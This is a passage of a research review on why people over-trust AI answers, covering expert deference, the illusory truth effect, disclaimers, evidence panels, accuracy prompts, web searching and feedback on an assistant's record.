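The experiment suggests that experience in a field protects people from persuasive wrong answers. It does not isolate the effect of polish, because an explanation adds reasons as well as fluent prose. The protection weakened when physicians saw the AI's diagnosis before forming their own. They then deferred to the AI more, especially when it gave an explanation. This is probably because physicians who have already reached a diagnosis can check the explanation against it, while those who read the explanation first may start from the AI's conclusion.

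Even experts who answer a question before seeing an AI's answer can change a right answer to a wrong one. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology, who answered 16 questions each. The physicians then saw an AI answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but in the 48 cases where a physician was initially right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer only 65% of the time.

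When no source seemed to support the wrong AI answer, physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases, compared with 8 of 23 when at least one source did. The sources may not explain all of this difference, because Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive and unsupportive ones at random. Physicians who already found the AI's answer plausible may have been more inclined to think its sources supported it. The study shows that experts remain vulnerable, but it had no lay participants to compare them with.

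Experts can also notice an error without acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. Their average agreement was 2.73 for the errors and 3.85 for the correct ratings. The AUC for telling the two apart was 0.77, well above the 0.59 to 0.60 that Steyvers and colleagues found among people reading AI models' usual explanations, though the tasks were too different to attribute the whole gap to expertise. The experts changed their own ratings in only 21% of cases after an error and 17% after a correct rating. Their caution limited the harm from errors, but it also meant that they gained little when the AI was right.

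Expertise also protects people only against errors they look for. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts assessed AI answers to scholarly questions in their fields. Only one set out to check the citations, and the others found wrong ones only by chance. Someone can know a subject well without knowing whether a particular article exists or contains what an answer attributes to it.

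Readers who miss an error have no reason to lower their trust. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read AI reasoning into which researchers had inserted mistakes. Those who noticed a mistake trusted the reasoning much less, while those who missed it trusted the reasoning almost as much as if it had been flawless. Missing steps were especially hard to catch. People missed the error and relied heavily on the answer in 27.5% of the cases with a missing step, compared with 14.5% of the cases with a contradiction. A careful reader can find a contradiction in the text, but usually has to know the subject to notice that something is missing.

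## Do warnings and labels work?

Readers who don't know enough to spot an error depend on someone else to alert them. The owners of a website displaying the polished capybara answer could add a general warning that some answers contain mistakes. They could explain the bias, telling readers that neat layout and repetition can make a claim seem truer than it is. Or they could attach a veracity cue to one claim, such as a note that the line about marsupials is false.

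Only the note identifies the false claim. Someone who takes a general warning seriously but knows nothing about capybaras can only trust every line a little less, which does not help them tell true claims from false ones. *Echoes of Doubt* cites research in which warnings led people to misclassify true information as false. A general warning can still help people tell the two apart if it prompts them to check claims, or if it weakens a bias that had been hiding the difference.

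### Warning people about repetition

Psychologists have tested warnings mainly against the effect of repetition. In *Unveiling the truth*, Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2016) told participants about the illusory truth effect and asked them to prevent it. In the first experiment, they advised participants to consider whether they had seen a statement earlier in the session, but this did not significantly reduce the effect. In the second, they added reminders of the warning and questions to make sure that participants understood it. The warning then reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

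The two results suggest that such a warning works only if people understand and remember it, although other differences between the experiments could also have mattered. Nadarevic and Aßfalg found no sign that people overcorrected by becoming too suspicious of repeated statements. Nadarevic and Ziegler, in *Do warnings eliminate the truth effect for mock tweets*, describe the same partial success in a 2020 study by Calio and colleagues. This is still better than the result of paying people for accuracy, which does not stop the effect, according to experiments that Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) cite.

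A much simpler warning may work if it comes early enough. Many researchers tell participants, before they read anything, that some of the statements will be false. For example, Calio, Nadarevic and Musch (2025), in *Assessing the truth effect's reliability and test–retest stability*, told people that the statements they were about to sort by topic could be true or false. Jalbert, Newman and Schwarz (2020), in *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True*, tested this routine instruction in three experiments. The effect of repetition was more than twice as large without it, and the instruction still made a difference three to six days later.

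Claims in everyday life rarely come with such a warning, so Jalbert and colleagues conclude that the usual experiments underestimate the effect. If they are right, the pooled estimate of 0.37 is too low for people who read without suspicion. Most of the evidence on repetition would also come from people who were influenced by it despite a mild warning.

The timing of a warning seems to matter. A reviewer in the *Peer Review File* (2026) for the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues notes that Jalbert and colleagues' warning had no effect when people got it only before the final judgment. The reviewer suggests that asking people whether a statement is true already alerts them that it might not be. PsyPost's *New psychology research reveals the insidious nature of bullshit* describes another experiment, in which half of the students got a warning before they first read the statements and half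 only before they rated 88 old and new ones. The early warning reduced the effect of repetition.

This is consistent with Nadarevic and Aßfalg, whose advice to look out for repeated statements applied when people judged them. They explained the bias and how to correct for it, which is more useful at that stage than a reminder that some statements are false. An early warning probably works differently, by making people doubt a claim as they read or hear it. *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect* reaches a similar conclusion, and finds that warnings mainly weaken the increase in perceived truth that comes from repetition.

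In the same research, experimenters mixed unfamiliar statements with obviously true or obviously false ones. People found the unfamiliar statements more credible among obvious truths than among obvious falsehoods, whether or not they had seen them before. One glaring mistake in an AI answer might therefore lower trust in the rest of the answer, including the correct parts.

### Why the pooled studies show no clear benefit

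Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference between studies with and without a warning. These are the average effects of repetition, with 95% intervals:

| When people got the warning | With a warning | Without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Before first reading the statements | 0.34 (0.25 to 0.43) | 0.44 (0.32 to 0.57) |
| Before judging them | 0.38 (0.27 to 0.48) | 0.37 (0.26 to 0.49) |

For warnings before the first reading, the averages differ by 0.10. Treating them as independent gives an interval of about −0.05 to 0.25 around that difference. Halving an effect of 0.44 would lower it by 0.22, which is inside the interval. The pooled studies therefore neither confirm nor rule out that an early warning halves the effect.

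Ye and colleagues also could not always tell whether people had been warned. This information was missing for 162 of the 366 effect sizes for warnings before the first reading, and for 259 for warnings before the judgment. They estimated the missing values statistically from the other features of each study. This keeps more studies in the analysis, but it can't show what the experimenters told people.

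The kind of warning matters too. Ye and colleagues excluded interventions designed to reduce the effect, which would include an explanation of the bias like the one Nadarevic and Aßfalg gave. Most of the remaining warnings were routine instructions. Some participants also had to judge truth when they first saw the statements, and Ye and colleagues suggest that a warning adds little for people already doing that.

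Finally, studies that include a warning may differ from other studies in ways that nobody recorded. Suppose a warning always halves the effect, but the studies with a warning happen to use statements that would otherwise show an effect of 0.70, while the studies without one use statements that show an effect of 0.38. The averages would then be 0.35 and 0.38, and the warning would appear to do almost nothing. Ye and colleagues adjusted for the differences they had coded, such as the type of statement and the delay, but could not adjust for the rest.

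The three experiments by Jalbert and colleagues avoid this problem because they gave the warning to some people and not to others, so they are better evidence about cause than the pooled comparison. However, they come from one research team, and the reduction may be smaller elsewhere. An early warning probably weakens the effect of repetition, but it is uncertain by how much.

### Marking a particular claim

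Cues about whether a statement is true have much larger effects. When people first saw a statement without a cue, repetition had an average effect of 0.43. The effect was 0.70 when a cue marked the statement as true and −0.18 (95% interval −0.33 to −0.03) when a cue marked it as false, so people later found statements marked as false less believable than new ones. This reversal comes from averages that do not adjust for other differences between studies. After adjustment, marking a statement as false still lowered the effect by 0.66 compared with no cue.

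The size of the reduction depended on the type of cue:

| Sign that the statement is false | Change in the effect of repetition | 95% interval | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction after all the statements | −1.12 | −1.51 to −0.73 | 7 |
| Correction straight after the statement | −0.91 | −1.44 to −0.39 | 2 |
| Unreliable source | −0.73 | −0.95 to −0.50 | 16 |
| Wording such as "it is unlikely that" | −0.57 | −0.87 to −0.29 | 7 |
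| Label | 0.04 | −0.29 to 0.38 | 5 |

Ye and colleagues report these figures as effect sizes, but they make more sense as changes from the effect of repetition without a cue. Their average, weighted by the number of effect sizes, is −0.68, which is close to the adjusted difference of −0.66 and far from the overall effect of −0.18. If so, repetition had an effect of about −0.69 after a delayed correction (0.43 − 1.12) and about 0.47 after a label.

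All these figures rest on a small number of studies, and the one for immediate corrections rests on only two effect sizes, too few to say much. Findings on source cues also vary more than the figure suggests. In the experiment by Begg and colleagues, knowing that a source was lying did not protect people. Whether such a cue helps probably depends on whether people still remember the source when they judge the claim.

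The table shows no clear benefit from labels, though the interval allows for a moderate reduction in the effect, and labels vary. Ye and colleagues cite research in which calling a statement false eliminated the effect, while saying that fact-checkers disputed it, which leaves open who is right, did little. A correction may also be easier to remember than a label because it can give the right answer as well as reject the wrong one. Someone who reads that capybaras are rodents can recall that fact later, whereas a warning symbol helps only if the reader remembers which sentence it was next to.

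These studies also tested labels that people had to remember. Ye and colleagues excluded studies that displayed labels during the judgment, so people saw a label when they first read a statement and judged the statement later without it. The poor result therefore doesn't show that labels fail when readers can see them while deciding whether to believe a claim.

### Disclaimers on chatbots

Chatbot companies mostly use general warnings because they don't know in advance which answers will be wrong. *AI talking science*, by Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, tested such a warning with 508 adults in Germany. Participants imagined that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles, and read a conversation about it between a user and a chatbot called ChatAI. Some first read that ChatAI's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality.

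The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot (a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations, p = 0.114) or how credible they found its information (about 0.12, p = 0.152). The study had a 92% chance of detecting a difference of 0.30 standard deviations, so it is good evidence against a moderate effect but could easily have missed a small one. People's ratings were much more closely related to their existing attitude to chatbots than to the disclaimer.

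Many participants may not have taken in the disclaimer, since 55% failed a question about whether they had received information on the chatbot's data sources. Excluding them did not substantially change the result, so inattention is probably not the whole explanation. Greussing and colleagues suggest that the disclaimer may have been too general, or that the advice fitted what people already believed.

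In the experiment, a vague disclaimer did little to reduce trust. But all the advice in the conversation was correct, so lower ratings would not have been an improvement, and the experiment could not test whether a disclaimer helps people recognise errors.

A second experiment, with 1,059 people, suggests that the way an answer is displayed can matter more than a disclaimer. Some participants saw the sunscreen information appear gradually, as in a live chat, and others saw it all at once under headings. Those who saw it gradually rated it as more objective, trustworthy and credible, whether it came from ChatAI or from a human scientist. This is some evidence that headings don't always make a text more convincing, although the two versions also differed in timing.

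Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, used a misleading article. In two experiments with 1,223 American adults, most participants read an argument for trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. ChatGPT wrote the arguments and the researchers edited them. A control group read something that did not argue for the policy. Everyone then rated their trust in AI-generated information and their agreement with claims about the policy, which the researchers used to measure how far participants relied on the article.

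Some readers saw ChatGPT's own disclaimer after the article: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Others first read an explanation of why AI text can be biased or false, which psychologists call an inoculation because it is meant to prepare people to resist misleading claims. In the second experiment, some readers also got a correction after the article, which said that fact-checkers had found its arguments misleading and summarised the criticisms of the policy. The table compares each group with people who read the same article under ChatGPT's name and got nothing else:

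| Addition to the article | Trust in AI information | Reliance on the article |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer afterwards | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Explanation beforehand | Lower | No reliable change |
| Correction afterwards | No reliable change | Lower |
| Explanation and correction | Lower | Lower, and close to the control group |

The explanation lowered trust in AI information by about 0.4 standard deviations in both experiments, but people still relied on the article. In the second experiment, the explanation included a warning that AI tools can invent statistics, quotations and experts. The article contained such inventions, including a study by a nonexistent professor, but readers could know about the problem and still have no way of telling from the text that this professor was made up. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people distrusted AI in general but did not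 know enough economics to find the flaws in the article's arguments.

The explanation may have reduced reliance. In the second experiment, it lowered reliance by 0.25 standard deviations, which was not significant (p = 0.071), while the correction produced a significant reduction of 0.36. These two reductions did not differ reliably. Each group had only about 100 people, and an experiment would need about 250 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.25. Tech Policy Press' *A policy playbook to inoculate the public against AI text falsehoods* describes a review in which brief advance explanations lowered the credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. However, the first experiment by Spearing and colleagues found that the explanation had almost no effect on reliance.

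Nobody in these experiments read an accurate AI article after the explanation, so the results can't show whether people got better at telling accurate articles from misleading ones. Someone who has learned to distrust AI might also reject good information. Spearing and colleagues mention ease of reading as one possible reason people believed the misleading articles, but these were all equally well written, so the results don't show that polish made them persuasive.

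### Showing readers the evidence

A website could also show readers how much evidence supports an answer. This is a veracity cue, because it describes that answer rather than AI in general. *Beyond "Made with AI"* tested this with 81 people who had no expert knowledge of the topics. Each person read three short summaries, on silk, matcha and quantum computing, and rated how factual they were from 0 to 10. Some summaries were true, and others were fabricated in the same scholarly style, with details such as a "Hua Dynasty" that never existed.

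Each person saw one summary with no extra information, one with a banner saying that AI had made it, and one with a panel that listed its sources and how many of its claims had support. The researchers set the panel by hand so that it was always correct. The average ratings were:

| Display | Fabricated summaries | True summaries | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 | 1.66 |
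| Evidence panel | 3.93 | 8.08 | 4.15 |

Without any display, people rated fabricated and true summaries about the same (p = 0.43). The evidence panel lowered ratings of fabrications and raised ratings of true summaries, producing a gap of 4.15 points, or 1.82 standard deviations. A general warning would probably not have both effects.

The gap for the banner is puzzling because the banner appeared on both true and fabricated summaries, so it gave no clue which was which. The choice of topics may explain the gap. With the banner, the fabricated summary was always about quantum computing, and the true ones were about silk or matcha. With no display, it was the other way round. If people found claims about quantum computing harder to believe, that would have widened the gap with the banner and narrowed the gap with no display. It would not explain the large gap with the evidence panel, where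 the fabricated summary was always about matcha.

The researchers take the ratings of plain text as evidence of their "Fluency Trap", and some participants said they judged by how well the text read. But the experiment had no less fluent version, so it does not isolate the effect of fluency. People who know little about matcha might be just as likely to miss an invented molecule in a badly written summary.

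The panel's success also depended on its accuracy. The researchers separately built a working detector, which splits an answer into claims, searches the web for support and gives more weight to reputable sources. It also has the AI model answer the same question five times, and lowers the score if the answers contradict one another. They tested it on 200 answers from GPT-4o mini, 41 of which contained errors according to another AI model. The detector's AUC for telling sound answers from faulty ones was 0.535 (95% interval 0.43 to 0.64), where 0.5 is chance. It did poorly partly because a web search can find plenty of sources that support a popular misconception. The contradiction check alone had a higher AUC of 0.60.

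A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that people respond only to the panel, giving 8.08 when it reports strong support and 3.93 when it reports none. With a two-way panel, the AUC equals its average accuracy on true and fabricated summaries:

> gap = 4.15 × (2 × AUC − 1)

With an AUC of 0.535, the gap shrinks from 4.15 points to 0.29. Readers would trust many fabrications more than if they had seen no panel, because the panel would wrongly present them as reliable. Keeping even half of the gap would require an AUC of 0.75. A detector built on a newer model might reach that, but the experiment gives no evidence of how people would respond to a panel that is sometimes wrong.

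## Do reflection, checking and feedback work?

An evidence panel helps only if whoever runs it can tell which claims are wrong. Readers without one can still try to protect themselves by asking whether each claim is true as they read it, taking more time, looking the claim up, or tracking how often the chatbot turns out to be right.

### Judging truth on first reading

Psychologists have mostly tested careful reading as a defence against repetition. With an accuracy focus, people judge whether each statement is true when they first read it, instead of rating how interesting it is. *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth* (Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh, 2020) compared the two tasks using falsehoods such as "The fastest land animal is the leopard".

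In the last two of their four experiments, with 68 and 89 students, a multiple-choice test at the end showed which facts each student knew. The table shows how much repetition raised the ratings of falsehoods on a scale from 1 to 6:

| First task and delay | Known to be false | Not known to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Rated interest, judged immediately | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Rated truth, judged immediately | −0.12 | 0.15 |
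| Rated interest, judged two days later | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Rated truth, judged two days later | −0.09 | 0.17 |

Judging truth first removed the effect of repetition for falsehoods that students could correct. The two negative figures are too small to show that it reversed the effect. Judging truth first made no difference for falsehoods they could not correct.

Asking "is this true?" probably helps because it prompts people to search their memory. Participants also spent longer judging truth than judging interest (5.6 seconds against 4.1 in the first experiment), but if the extra time explained the benefit, it should have helped with unfamiliar falsehoods too.

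The pooled studies show a similar benefit. Ye and colleagues give these averages for the effect of repetition after different first tasks:

| First task | g | 95% interval | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging truth | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 | 78 |
| An unrelated task | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 | 213 |
| Only reading or listening | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 | 73 |

After adjustment for other differences between the studies, judging truth lowered the illusory truth effect by 0.32 compared with doing an unrelated task and by 0.46 compared with only reading or listening. In two experiments with 575 participants, Calvillo and Smelter (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, also found that repetition had a smaller effect when people had first judged the accuracy of news headlines.

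These averages are lower than Brashier and colleagues' results would suggest. Most of the pooled studies use statements that hardly anyone knows, so an accuracy focus should have made little difference if it worked only through knowledge. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* provides a clearer example, using claims about products from invented brands, which nobody could have known anything about. In one experiment, 527 people read the claims, and repetition raised their truth ratings about a minute later. In another, 519 people judged whether the claims were true as they read them, and repetition then had no significant effect.

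The researchers suggest that people mentally tag each claim they judge as "true" or "false". When they see the claim again, they recall the tag and have less need to rely on how easy the claim is to process. The researchers cite as evidence that people who had judged the claims later gave slightly lower ratings to claims that had carried an advertising label (p = 0.033). But people who had only read the claims showed almost the same difference (p = 0.052), so this is weak support for the tagging explanation.

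A simpler possibility is that people like to be consistent, so someone who rated a claim 3 out of 6 a minute ago may give it 3 again. Brashier and colleagues told participants not to worry about matching their earlier ratings, which may be one reason repetition still raised the truth ratings of unfamiliar falsehoods.

### How long the protection lasts

Judging whether a claim is true reduces the effect of repetition only while the person remembers the judgment. The product-claims paper cites an experiment by Nadarevic and Erdfelder in which the effect returned after a week, even though people had judged truth at the start. The results of Hasher and colleagues also fit this explanation, since they found the effect in people who judged truth from the start, in sessions two weeks apart.

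Ye and colleagues conclude that the protection disappears after about two days. Their evidence includes Brashier and colleagues, but that study found that the protection was still there after two days for falsehoods that students could correct. Both findings could be right if there are two kinds of protection. People may forget their verdict on an unfamiliar claim within days, but someone who knows that the cheetah is the fastest land animal will still know it a week later. Whether they would still think of that fact when they needed it is uncertain, because Brashier and colleagues did not test a longer delay. Forgetting may not be the whole explanation, because Ye and colleagues report that the pattern remains after researchers account for people's memory of the statements.

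### The first judgment can still be wrong

Focusing on accuracy when first reading a claim stops repetition from raising belief in it later. But people often overrate an AI answer the first time they read it, before any repetition.

In Brashier and colleagues' third experiment, students spent the first phase judging whether statements were true. They then rated new falsehoods, and the ones they could not correct received an average rating of 3.87, on the "true" side of the scale's midpoint of 3.5. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, longer AI explanations also swayed participants, even though their only task was to judge accuracy.

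Weak evidence suggests that the habit of judging truth carries over to new claims. In the same experiment by Brashier and colleagues, students who had judged truth in the first phase gave an average truth rating of 2.44 to new falsehoods that they could correct, compared with 2.66 among students who had rated interest. In the next experiment, the difference was only 0.06 two days after the first phase. Even if the habit does carry over, it can help only readers who already know the answer.

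Focusing on accuracy should help readers most when they see a claim from an AI answer again. A reader who spotted the capybara error the first time would be less likely to accept it later.

### More time, more money and harder print

Having more time to think does not clearly weaken the effect of repetition, and it is of little use to someone who has no relevant knowledge to retrieve. If repetition worked mainly through hasty judgments that reflection corrects, it should have a larger effect on people in a hurry. Ye and colleagues found an average effect of 0.42 when people had five seconds or less to judge each statement and 0.37 when they had unlimited time. The difference was not significant, and the first average has a wide interval, from 0.19 to 0.64. They also cite experiments by Nadarevic, Schnuerch and Stegemann in which time pressure did not increase the effect.

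Spending more time on the first reading may strengthen the illusory truth effect. The effect averaged 0.48 in studies that showed each statement for more than five seconds and 0.34 in studies that let people set their own pace, though the difference was less clear under other assumptions about missing data. Brashier and colleagues describe a study in which repetition had a larger effect when people had related the statements to their own lives than when they had only reported where each one appeared on the screen. Thinking hard about a claim therefore does not protect people unless they also ask whether it is true.

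Paying people for accuracy does not seem to help either. Nieman Lab's *Paying people to be more mindful of the truth* (2021) describes two experiments in which Brashier offered participants a $1 bonus for accuracy. The first experiment mentioned the bonus once, and the second reminded people of it repeatedly. The bonus made no difference in either experiment, and analytic thinkers responded to it no more than others did. A dollar is a small reward, but the result matches other experiments in which paying for accuracy did not reduce the effect of repetition. A bonus gives people a reason to try harder but no information about which claims are false.

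Another idea is to make text harder to read, so that readers slow down and think. Alter and colleagues reported in 2007 that students made fewer mistakes on the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers, when it was printed in a hard-to-read typeface. The experiment had only 40 participants. In 2015, Meyer and colleagues combined its data with those from 16 attempts to replicate it and found that the hard-to-read typeface slowed people down slightly but had no effect on how many problems they solved.

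Song and Schwarz's Moses experiment is still evidence that difficult type can help people notice errors. But in Aktepe and Heck's study, faint print only slowed participants down. Using a difficult typeface for a chatbot's answers would probably slow readers down without making them much better at judging the answers.

### Answering before seeing the AI's advice

Designers can change when people see AI text without changing the text itself. Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021 by asking people to replace ingredients in meals to reduce carbohydrates. Some participants had to choose an answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for the suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked. Overall, people followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when they immediately saw the suggestion with an explanation. The designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking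 (those with a high "need for cognition") more than others. People also gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, which makes companies less likely to adopt them.

Later studies with doctors had mixed results. In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, physicians deferred to the AI less when they formed their own diagnosis first. The physicians tested by Chanda and colleagues also answered first, but they still gave up some correct answers. People who answer first still have to decide which answer to believe when theirs differs from the AI's.

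### Looking things up

Readers who don't know enough to judge an answer can look it up. In an experiment for *The Decision to Verify* (May 2026), Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. One question was which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognise themselves in a mirror. The chatbot was right on half the questions. Participants could question it further, press a button to search the web, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

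Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check. People did not check wrong answers reliably more or less often than correct ones.

People who visited more ordinary websites were no more accurate. Those who generally consulted other AI tools were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues suggest checking with AI as an alternative to web search. However, individuals were no more accurate on questions where they used other AI tools more than usual. People who use several AI tools may therefore be more accurate for other reasons.

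Yazan and colleagues conclude that access to search does not eliminate overreliance, and participants kept accepting wrong answers. But every participant could search, so the experiment cannot show how much search helped. The questions were also unusually hard to check, because the researchers chose ones on which online sources conflict and took the chatbot's wrong answers from common mistakes in search results. On the mirror question, for example, the correct answer is bottlenose dolphins, but many websites give Asian elephants. Search would probably help more with questions on which reliable sources agree.

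Earlier studies that Yazan and colleagues describe also suggest that searching can help or harm. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues on medical questions, searching the web reduced blind agreement with an AI and improved accuracy, although people with access to the AI still did worse overall than people without it. In five experiments by Aslett and colleagues on false news, searching made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true. Searching can lead people to other pages that repeat the same false claim.

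General scepticism was a poor substitute for checking. Participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers, but also more of its right ones, and were slightly less accurate overall. Participants who felt familiar with the topic accepted more of the chatbot's wrong answers.

The researchers also rewrote the chatbot's answers for half of the participants in a warm tone, with emojis and the opening "Amazing question!", while keeping the claims the same. Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer (p = 0.030). The estimated effect on right answers was nearly as large (p = 0.057), which suggests that warmth raised agreement in general. The evidence is weak, because the estimate for all answers together was smaller and not significant (p = 0.077). If the effect is real, an answer's style can influence people even when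 they have access to search.

### Learning from an assistant's record

People could also learn how far to trust a chatbot from how often it has been right. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in four experiments, published in November 2026 as *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant and could change their answers.

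The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four discussions it was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the group. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant's original answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, and others got no feedback. The table shows how often people adopted the advisor's answer in the fifth discussion:

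| Experiment and advisor | Feedback | Previously always right | Previously right half the time | Previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: AI conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second: AI conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third: AI conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Third: AI conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| Third: AI hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| Third: AI hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
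| Fourth: AI conversation | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| Fourth: human conversation | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, ended with a question each person had been unsure about. With feedback, people relied more on an assistant that had been right, but one that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of them to switch, when about 40% would have been expected to switch by chance. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no difference.

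The third experiment is the strongest test, because Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. At the end, the assistant always argued for the wrong answer to the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. Without feedback, the previously wrong assistant persuaded 48% of students and the previously right one 38%. This shows that these students had failed to learn which assistant was bad, but not that people prefer a bad one, because the difference was not significant.

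Feedback reduced the influence of the previously wrong assistant from 48% to 21%. It also raised the influence of the previously right assistant from 38% to 67%, even though that assistant was now wrong. Relying more on a source with a good record is reasonable and should make people more accurate over many questions. But it helps them choose between sources more than between claims, and it makes a reliable source's occasional mistakes more persuasive.

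People sometimes noticed an assistant's errors without acting on them. In the second experiment, participants without feedback said that the always-right assistant had made fewer mistakes than the always-wrong one (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale), yet they followed both equally in the last discussion. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough to reject a particular answer but not to conclude that the assistant is unreliable.

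Trust also seemed to start high and fall with bad experiences, instead of growing with good ones. Most people ask a chatbot about things they do not know, and often they never find out whether it was right. Asking it questions they can already answer would give them some feedback, but a chatbot can do well on those and badly on others.

The experiments probably exaggerate how persuasive ordinary mistakes are, because the assistants had instructions to argue for wrong answers and could invent evidence. Participants also had no financial reason to be right, and all five discussions took place in one session.

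### Hints, people and long messages

Each hint in the third experiment was one sentence giving the assistant's answer without reasons. Hints persuaded 17% of people overall, while conversations persuaded 42%. The assistant was more persuasive when it could argue, but the difference cannot be attributed to fluency, because conversations add reasons, length and responses to objections as well as fluent prose.

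With feedback, a good record also made hints more persuasive. On the main measure, Jones and colleagues found no reliable difference between the record's effect on hints and its effect on conversations. People may simply have learned whether the assistant's answer was a good cue, without forming a closer relationship with the assistant. A secondary measure, the change in confidence, did suggest a larger effect in conversations (p = 0.049).

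The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors, and all participants got feedback. Across all five discussions, 83% of participants ended up with the AI's answer and 65% with the human's. These figures include participants who had agreed from the start. A good record reliably helped only the AI. The human advisors often knew little about the questions, and their explanations may have undermined even correct answers. The AI's messages were also about four times as long (a median of 237 characters against 56), which may have helped, but the longer messages also contained more arguments.

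### Confidence and careful thinking

People who were confident in their original answer were harder to persuade, and they resisted bad advice better than good advice. Unsure people followed both about equally. Jones and colleagues combined discussions from all four experiments in which the AI's record could not explain the results. Among people whose first answer was right, their model predicts that the AI would change the minds of 82% of those who were 50% confident, but only 60% of those who were 90% confident. Among people whose first answer was wrong, the figures are 83% and 77%.

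This advantage for the truth appeared only in conversations, perhaps because people can find flaws in a false argument when they discuss it. It also has limited practical value. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their original answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

People with a higher need for cognition were somewhat harder to persuade. In the first three experiments, the assistant's success rate was 3.9 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in this trait. The result was borderline after correcting for tests of several traits (p = 0.054), but the link with changes in confidence was clearer (p = 0.009). Self-rated expertise in physics, logic or probability did not predict resistance.

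De keersmaecker and colleagues, by contrast, found no link between analytic thinking and the effect of repetition. Careful thinkers may do better with an argument because they can look for its weak points, while a repeated sentence gives them nothing new to examine. But a person who resists every argument will also reject the correct ones, so being hard to persuade doesn't make someone accurate.
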